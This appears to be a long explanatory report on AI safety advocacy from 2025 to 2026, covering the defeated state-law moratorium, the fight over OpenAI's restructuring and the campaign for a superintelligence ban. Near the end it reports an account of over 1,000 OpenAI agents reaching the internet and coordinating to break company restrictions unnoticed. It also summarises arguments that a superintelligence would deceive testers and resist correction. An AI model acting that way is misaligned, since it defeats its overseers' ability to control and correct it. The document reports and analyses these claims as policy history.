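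Bannon also phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. At about six that evening he announced that she had done so. She confirmed it two hours later, and by nine she had filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

The moratorium's supporters still hoped Trump would rescue it. Cruz said the president supported the five-year version, and lobbyists expected a statement at one in the morning. Davis had texted Trump and called his staff to ask him not to intervene. No statement came, and at about four the remaining Republicans gave up.

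The moratorium had much more support than the 99–1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat it. The four were Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that the amendment would pass. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* that Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle.

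### Who worked with whom

Accounts differ on why Blackburn changed her mind. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute agreed that events had gone largely as the two men described. Transformer gave more credit to Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, whose campaigning and coalition-building may have been necessary. A spokesperson for Blackburn denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

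Blackburn's statement fits both accounts. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", which was the problem LawAI had found. She also said it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The mention of conservatives sounds more like Davis, who had complained that AI companies wanted to silence them. The LawAI analysis came out about ten hours before Davis called Bannon, and it gave a good reason to think the compromise was worse than the original. Nguyen does not say whether Davis had read it.

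Some of the cooperation is well documented. Safety groups and other advocacy groups circulated the LawAI analysis together. Bannon and Davis planned their broadcast and phone calls together. Blackburn, Cantwell and Collins sponsored the amendment across party lines. But the 17 governors who wrote jointly were all Republicans, and Paxton wrote to her senators separately.

There is less evidence of direct cooperation between safety groups and the populists. Neither Nguyen nor Transformer describes a meeting, call or joint letter between them, and Transformer reports only that both were pressing Blackburn at the same time. "Alliance" therefore somewhat overstates what happened in June 2025. The two groups knew about each other, wanted the same vote and praised each other afterward. They came closer to an alliance that October, when Bannon and several other conservatives signed the Statement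 on Superintelligence.

The episode does not fit neatly into either accommodation or opposition. The advocates were trying to defeat a policy that the White House wanted, and the calls from *War Room* listeners were a form of public pressure. But the safety groups did much of their own work as insiders would, having lawyers read a clause closely and taking the result to Senate offices. They lobbied the administration's allies on issues those allies already cared about. The analysis was about children and recording artists and did not mention extinction.

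### The defense bill and the executive order

"We're just getting started," Christopher Koopman, a supporter of preemption at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, said in the week of the vote. In November 2025, supporters tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass.

The coalition against the ban was even broader. It included Bannon, Hawley and Paul, the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier (UnHerd, 2025). More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters of protest, according to *A guide to the AI tribes* by Justen, who works for a journalism center that Coefficient Giving funds. Some Republicans suggested exempting state laws on child safety and fraud, but congressional leaders dropped the ban from the defense bill altogether (*Republicans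 drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

This second victory is better evidence of the coalition's strength than the 99–1 vote. In July the president had kept quiet, and many Republicans would probably have stood by the ban on state AI laws if he had spoken up for it. In November he openly demanded the ban and still did not get it. However, leaders have a strong reason to drop anything divisive from a defense bill, so the coalition could succeed by making the ban contentious, without having to win a vote.

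On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving broadband money not meant for building networks, a smaller version of Cruz's condition. Federal agencies were to develop national standards that could override state ones. Sacks stood beside the president at the signing. Bannon mocked Sacks's side for "two humiliating face plants" in Congress and called the order unenforceable.

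Bannon was roughly right about the law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it cannot cancel a state statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the same objection more carefully, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the order could still put pressure on states, because a governor who expects a federal lawsuit and a smaller broadband grant may decide that a bill is not worth the trouble, however a court would eventually rule.

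### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The administration had its clearest success in Colorado. The state had passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislature had amended the law before. They also did not settle whether the federal government could override the state's law.

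The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, tried another legal theory in July. It asked for comments on a policy statement saying that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Other states kept legislating. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI bill that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto. Illinois passed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The trade group had counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group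 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that was extra tax revenue that the group's economist expected from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also create federal rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose how they manage risk, report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and work with independent auditors.

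The draft was close to what many safety advocates had wanted from Congress for years, but it put them at odds with their own earlier position. They now had to decide how much state power to give up for a federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix and pass it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

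Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set terms for what their own agencies buy.

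On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption". State laws that protect people better than the federal law would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. The federal minimum wage works this way, since states may set a higher one. The change removes most of what the industry hoped to gain, because a company would still have to follow California's rules if they were stricter. Someone would also have to decide which of two quite different laws protects people better.

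By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text. Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state law. The December 2025 order and the state laws it was meant to stop were all still in force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but a bill that protects stricter state laws would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

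### What the alliance was worth

The alliance kept state legislatures free to act while Congress was passing almost nothing. The advocates could not have won this alone, because safety groups had little influence with Republican senators, whom the populists could frighten. Three months after the Senate vote, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Even Blackburn's five-year version of the moratorium would have covered most of the period in which many advocates expected AI to overtake human experts.

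The moratorium's defeat was much less clearly a victory for concern about catastrophe. According to Transformer, the moratorium would have passed if it had applied only to laws like SB 1047, and Mowshowitz wrote that the opposition that defeated it had essentially nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Blackburn's conduct supports both views. She was willing to let Cruz suspend every state law on the dangers of advanced AI as long as children and musicians were protected, and she withdrew when it turned out they might not be.

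Some advocates were also uneasy about their allies. Greene was best known nationally for her links to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The populists' dispute with the technology industry was partly about immigration, since they wanted fewer visas for the foreign engineers AI companies hire. Advocates who helped Bannon gain power in the Republican Party also strengthened his influence on immigration. Thierer described the populists as a movement "hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector", which is unfair to Paxton but less unfair to some of Bannon's guests. Most safety advocates like technology, as Justen points out, and want one particular kind to be made safer or developed more slowly.

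This damage seems smaller than critics feared, mainly because the coalition was so broad. Siding with Bannon was less compromising when Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and 17 governors also opposed the moratorium, and members could oppose one clause without endorsing each other's programs. The breadth also reduced the danger of partisan capture. In February 2025, Leicht had worried that Republicans saw safety rules as a Democratic cause, and had warned against "poisoned" wins alongside people with other complaints about AI. The moratorium fight instead split Republicans and gave some of them their own reason to defend state regulation.

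But a coalition like this is much better at blocking measures than at passing them. Amba Kak helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, she said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," but she thought it would be harder to say what the coalition did want. The populists also could not stop Trump from signing an order, although they could stop a bill in a closely divided Senate.

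The use of child safety is the hardest part of the bargain to judge. In June 2025, critics would have been mostly wrong to say that advocates who mainly feared superintelligence were using children to protect laws about something else. The LawAI analysis was an honest reading of the text, Blackburn stood to lose the laws she cared about, and groups such as Encode had worked on children's safety before the moratorium existed. The alliance therefore met Whittlestone's condition that the other benefit be real.

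The tactical problem is more serious. If Republican senators oppose preemption because of child safety, the industry can offer to leave child safety laws alone. Cruz made a poor version of that offer in June 2025, and some Republicans wanted to try again that November. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is a better version. It would leave state protections for minors in place but stop states from adding to AI developers' duties on catastrophic risk. A senator who opposed preemption only to protect children could vote for that bill in good conscience.

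## December 2024 to 2026: legal challenges to OpenAI's restructuring

While legislators argued over which AI laws the states could keep, some advocates turned to a much older state power, the authority of attorneys general to supervise charities. A charity controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. Safety advocates tried to stop the plan, as did labor leaders, law professors, former employees and Elon Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company.

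### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", not to produce private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders, including Sam Altman and Musk, feared that Google would build AGI first and answer to its shareholders.

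Donors gave $130.5 million, far less than the computing would cost. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company that could raise money from investors, and put the nonprofit in charge of it. In an open letter of April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, listed the limits OpenAI had placed on the company:

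- The nonprofit's board controlled it, and the directors' legal duty was to the mission.
- Investors' profits had a cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.
- Most directors could not own a stake in the company.
- AGI itself, if OpenAI built it, would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft, the main investor, would have no right to it.

OpenAI had also promised in its Charter, a published statement of its principles, that if a careful project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. As late as May 2023, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission.

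Under the December 2024 plan, the company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and spend the proceeds on health care, education and science.

Suppose OpenAI's testers suspected that a new model worth billions of dollars in revenue could help someone make a pathogen. Under the old structure, the directors had to hold the model back if releasing it threatened the mission, even if the company never made a profit. If they released it anyway, an attorney general could take them to court. Under the restructuring plan, the directors would also have had to consider what a delay would cost investors. Only shareholders could have sued them for getting the balance wrong, and shareholders seldom sue over profitable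 decisions.

Safety advocates cared about OpenAI's restructuring because no federal law let officials stop a dangerous release, so a board with a duty to the public was one of the few safeguards available. In the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who helped lead the coalition, said the main worry was who would own and control AGI once it existed.

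Advocates were defending the nonprofit board's legal power to restrain the company, but the board had struggled to use it the only time that power was publicly tested. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

### Who could go to court

Few of these people could sue. A charity exists to serve the public, but if any member of the public could sue it, it might spend its donations on lawyers. American states therefore leave most enforcement of charities' legal duties to the attorney general. Outsiders with a special interest in a charity can sometimes sue, but courts apply that exception narrowly.

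OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar role under a state law that covers out-of-state charities with assets in California. Either attorney general could have sued to block the restructuring, so OpenAI needed both not to object. Both are Democrats who did not answer to the White House.

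Musk could bring claims that the advocates could not, because he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. He also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and others had profited unfairly from the charity. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August, before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan.

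Everyone else could write an amicus brief (a written argument given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case), petition the attorneys general, or publish an open letter. Judges and attorneys general can ignore briefs and petitions, but both are inexpensive.

### The failed injunction

Musk asked the federal court in November 2024 for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. In late December, Encode, the youth group that had sponsored SB 1047, asked to file an amicus brief supporting him.

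Judges rarely grant preliminary injunctions. The person asking usually has to show that he will probably win the case and that waiting would cause him harm that money could not repair. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a stretch. She refused the injunction in March but offered an early trial.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to enter the same case with a brief arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit that month. In May, the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims and let others proceed.

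### The letter to the attorneys general

The Not For Private Gain letter, dated April 17, 2025, was addressed to Bonta and Jennings rather than to the court. More than 30 people signed it, including ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Two Encode staff members signed, as did Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy was about to run out of money.

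OpenAI justified the plan mainly by the need to compete, saying that investors and skilled staff wanted ordinary shares, which its rivals could offer. The signatories replied that beating its rivals was not OpenAI's purpose, and that its founders had deliberately accepted some competitive disadvantage. They argued that competition could justify the plan only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. They also argued that the best reason to prefer OpenAI was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

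The signatories wrote that if the worry was China, OpenAI could help another American company instead of racing it. They also argued that no payment could fairly compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, because no sum would buy the same influence over AGI. They compared the idea to a hypothetical charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

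The argument about price was the strongest in law, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose and not for good causes in general. The argument about competition was weaker, because controlling OpenAI would give the nonprofit little influence if nobody invested in the company, and the Charter itself says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to be effective. But the signatories had a good answer to investors' demands for a simpler financial structure, which was that OpenAI had never explained why it could not simplify its finances and keep the nonprofit in charge.

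The signatories were also fairly candid about catastrophe, citing OpenAI's own warning that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world" and the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman had signed. Bonta and Jennings only had to hold a charity to a purpose it had adopted because of these fears, and did not have to decide whether the fears were sound.

### OpenAI changes its plan

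On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, though the for-profit company would still become a PBC. OpenAI said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general.

A week later, the coalition wrote back to Bonta and Jennings that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" (Not For Private Gain, 2025) but needed more detail. "Control" could mean running the company or only choosing its directors.

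OpenAI also faced a separate petition to Bonta from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. In its reply of May 15, OpenAI (2025) described its charitable mission as its "North Star" and said its structure had changed because of intense competition from companies seeking private gain. It conceded that the nonprofit's oversight had put off some investors. Critics complained that OpenAI attacked Musk at length and grouped its other opponents with him.

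### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, through a recapitalization, an exchange of one set of ownership rights for another. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the new company, and Microsoft received about 27%. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments.

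The most important commitment is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and to give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

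In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley and representatives of Encode and a legal advocacy group compared the result with what came before:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
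| Attorneys general can oversee the company | Yes | No | Partly, through the nonprofit and the 20 commitments |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and help a safer project | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold |

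They called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. That seems fair, since the nonprofit had kept its veto over dangerous releases, which mattered most to people worried about catastrophe, but had lost its claim to AGI and to the largest profits.

The veto also has weaknesses. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people would have to approve a release as managers and then review it on the public's behalf. The committee's exact powers rest on a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The Charter's promise to stop competing isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. And the nonprofit's right to extra shares depends on the company growing tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

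Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. If each share carries one vote, a nonprofit with 26% cannot block a removal alone, but overriding the nonprofit would take about nine-tenths of the other shares. The foundation's stake has since fallen to 22.5%, which makes overriding it slightly easier.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. The attorneys general could strengthen the veto by enforcing the commitments, but safety was not their only interest. The first commitment in Bonta's memorandum is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. The commitments also don't protect employees who raise concerns, and OpenAI dismissed three safety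 researchers a year later.

### The trial

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, rejected the deal the next day. "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk sought Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, which made the case look less like a rival's attempt to enrich himself.

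When Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Her answer disappointed anyone hoping for a public hearing on the dangers of AI. Under questioning, Musk conceded that his company xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Field (2026) reported in The Verge that the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment failed because of this limit, and that a third claim failed because it depended on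 one of them.

The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets, because they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate the restructuring or show that the advocates' legal argument was wrong. The advocates had objected to a plan announced in December 2024, so nobody could say they had waited too long.

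Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Miami Herald reported that Gonzalez Rogers warned him an appeal might be difficult, because the date a time limit ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

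The verdict removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. In June the company, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The October 2025 conditions still apply and will matter more once the company answers to many more shareholders.

### Who changed the outcome

The attorneys general had nearly all the legal power. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than six months before the open letter, in response to news reports about OpenAI's intentions. Bonta's inquiry was older, since he told Fortune (2025) that it had lasted about a year and a half. Jennings's office later stated that OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also named both offices when it announced the change.

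The advocates therefore did not start the investigations, and they could not have forced OpenAI to do anything. Their influence is easier to see in the terms the attorneys general set. In April 2025 the advocates asked whether the new company would keep the Charter's promise to stop and assist, and in October the attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions they had won. The attorneys general also required a majority-independent board and a duty to put the mission first in safety decisions, both of which resemble demands in the letter.

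This is suggestive but not proof. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, who could have read the Charter for themselves. The change of plan came 18 days after the date on the letter, but by then the attorneys general had been talking to OpenAI for months. The advocates probably made the deal better on safety, though there would probably have been some deal without them. Public pressure may also have made it harder for two elected officials to approve a weak one.

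Musk's contribution was mostly indirect. He failed to get an injunction before OpenAI changed its plan, and he lost the trial after the recapitalization. But the advocates used material from his case. Their letter quotes a 2015 email, made public as an exhibit to Musk's complaint, in which Altman proposed a nonprofit so that the technology would belong "to the world". They also took OpenAI's argument about competition from its filings in the lawsuit. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to value the nonprofit's stake at the $30 billion reported the month before.

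Advocates achieved this good result with some legal work and a website. It also shows that those who opposed an AI company did not need a sympathetic president or Congress if they could find another official with the power and duty to listen. But they cannot repeat it elsewhere, because Google, Meta and xAI have no controlling charity whose purpose an attorney general could enforce.

### The cost of standing beside Musk

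In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticized it, seeking their communications about Musk and about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, the California safety law.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas that October. He said OpenAI had found it suspicious that several groups publicly opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode denied that Musk funded it. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that safety groups said OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics, and that many of the nonprofit leaders he approached would speak only anonymously for fear of retaliation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had not received a subpoena, thought the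 purpose was to silence critics and discourage other groups. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI demanded. Encode had offered a brief supporting Musk's side of a lawsuit, and a defendant may fairly ask whether the other party arranged it. Encode also had a faint connection to Musk through money from the Future of Life Institute, to which he gave $10 million in 2015. But the institute had since received a far larger gift from Vitalik Buterin, and nobody has published evidence that Musk directed any of these groups. Kwon's explanation does not cover the demands about SB 53, a state bill on safety plans that had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. A subpoena is also a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI, whatever the company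 intends by it.

Musk was an awkward ally for other reasons. He had tried to buy OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission, and he would profit if a court slowed it down. He had supported SB 1047, but in 2026 xAI sued to overturn Colorado's AI law. His aims also differed from the advocates' once there was a deal, because Toberoff wanted to undo it and the coalition hoped to see it enforced.

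In hindsight, Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit looks like a small mistake. The judge refused the injunction anyway, and the brief gave OpenAI its best excuse for treating independent critics as Musk's agents. The letter to the attorneys general did more good and did not depend on Musk winning. Bonta had refused to join Musk's lawsuit, but he could hear the same complaint from economists and former employees without appearing to help a competitor. The advocates could have used the public documents from Musk's lawsuit without supporting him in it.

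## From October 2025: the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

The fight over OpenAI was about who would control superintelligence if the company built it. On October 22, 2025, six days before OpenAI completed its restructuring, the Future of Life Institute asked in a public statement that nobody build it for now.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

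### From a pause to a prohibition

The same institute had organized the pause letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and within a year or so a limit set at GPT-4 was out of date.

The new statement sets conditions for lifting the ban rather than a time limit, so the demand does not expire if it is ignored. It also allows much more than the 2023 letter did. A company could train a better chatbot, or a system that designs drugs, without violating the proposed ban. Seven weeks earlier, Leicht had complained that a movement needs a fixed demand while the right AI policy keeps changing. A ban on superintelligence partly answers this complaint because it does not become obsolete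 when the next model comes out.

The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, how public support would be measured, or whether one country should impose the ban before others agree. The institute wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, and fewer of them would have signed a detailed policy.

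### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares had called for a ban five weeks earlier in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and can neither choose nor inspect the goals a system ends up with. A superintelligence would probably pursue goals its makers never intended, and would be able to defeat any attempt to correct it. They add that engineers normally learn from failures, but could not learn from the first failure with a superintelligence because it would kill everyone.

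If they are right, a ban has to be worldwide, since it would not matter which country built the system. They propose a treaty that would put the most powerful AI chips in data centers under international monitoring. They suggest letting people keep only about eight of the best chips of 2024 elsewhere, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. As a last resort, governments would have to be willing to destroy a data center that broke the rules.

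Hardly any politician would endorse that, and signing the statement did not require it. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 5% could sign, and so could someone who only thinks voters should have a say.

### Who signed, and who did not

The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the Future of Life Institute, they also included the businessman Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate, in its headline. The organisers presumably asked the prince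 to sign because he would attract press coverage.

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, soon reported more than 29,000. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the petition site Ekō. Another Future of Life Institute page, updated after March 2026, seems to put the total at 134,015. Signing took a minute and committed nobody to anything, so the range of well-known signatories is better evidence of support than the total.

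Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all signed the 2023 statement calling mitigation of the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they did not sign this one. An OpenAI blog post from that autumn, which Alex Sobel quoted in LabourList, helps explain the company's position. OpenAI wrote that no one should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that this "requires more technical work". The signatories wanted to prohibit *development*, but OpenAI expects to learn how to control superintelligence by building increasingly capable systems.

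The signatories would answer that a system clever enough to deceive its testers may be dangerous before anyone releases it. Events in 2026 gave this view some support. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

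Some of the companies' staff disagreed with their employers. In September 2026 a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed an American bill to ban superintelligence. The engineer, Swante Scholz, wrote that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### The bills in London and Washington

A criminal law needs more precise terms than a statement does. Two bills introduced in September 2026 tried to define what companies would be forbidden to do.

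In Britain, Sobel used a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", Pinsent Masons reported. The British terms below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill. The American terms come from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

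| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| What else it would stop | AI research that AI systems largely direct themselves | Any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and all advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place |
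| Penalty for individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Penalty for companies | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | The "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Ministers must seek a treaty banning superintelligence | The government must pursue international agreements and use export controls |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Introduced, without government support | Introduced, without a vote |

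Neither bill had a realistic chance of passing in 2026. Lawmakers often propose private members' bills like Sobel's to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. Sobel hoped to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centers to build it, and that training an advanced language model there was illegal under copyright law, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated the law. A developer who copies work without permission risks a lawsuit from its owners, but that is not a ban, and the copying is unlikely to be a crime.

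Narayan's argument about the data centers was stronger. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban would restrict little and prevent little. The draft bill applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so it could cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not a company that does all its work in California and Texas. For the rest of the world, the bill's duty to seek a treaty may matter more. Ministers would have to hold at least two high-level international meetings a year and report to Parliament on their progress.

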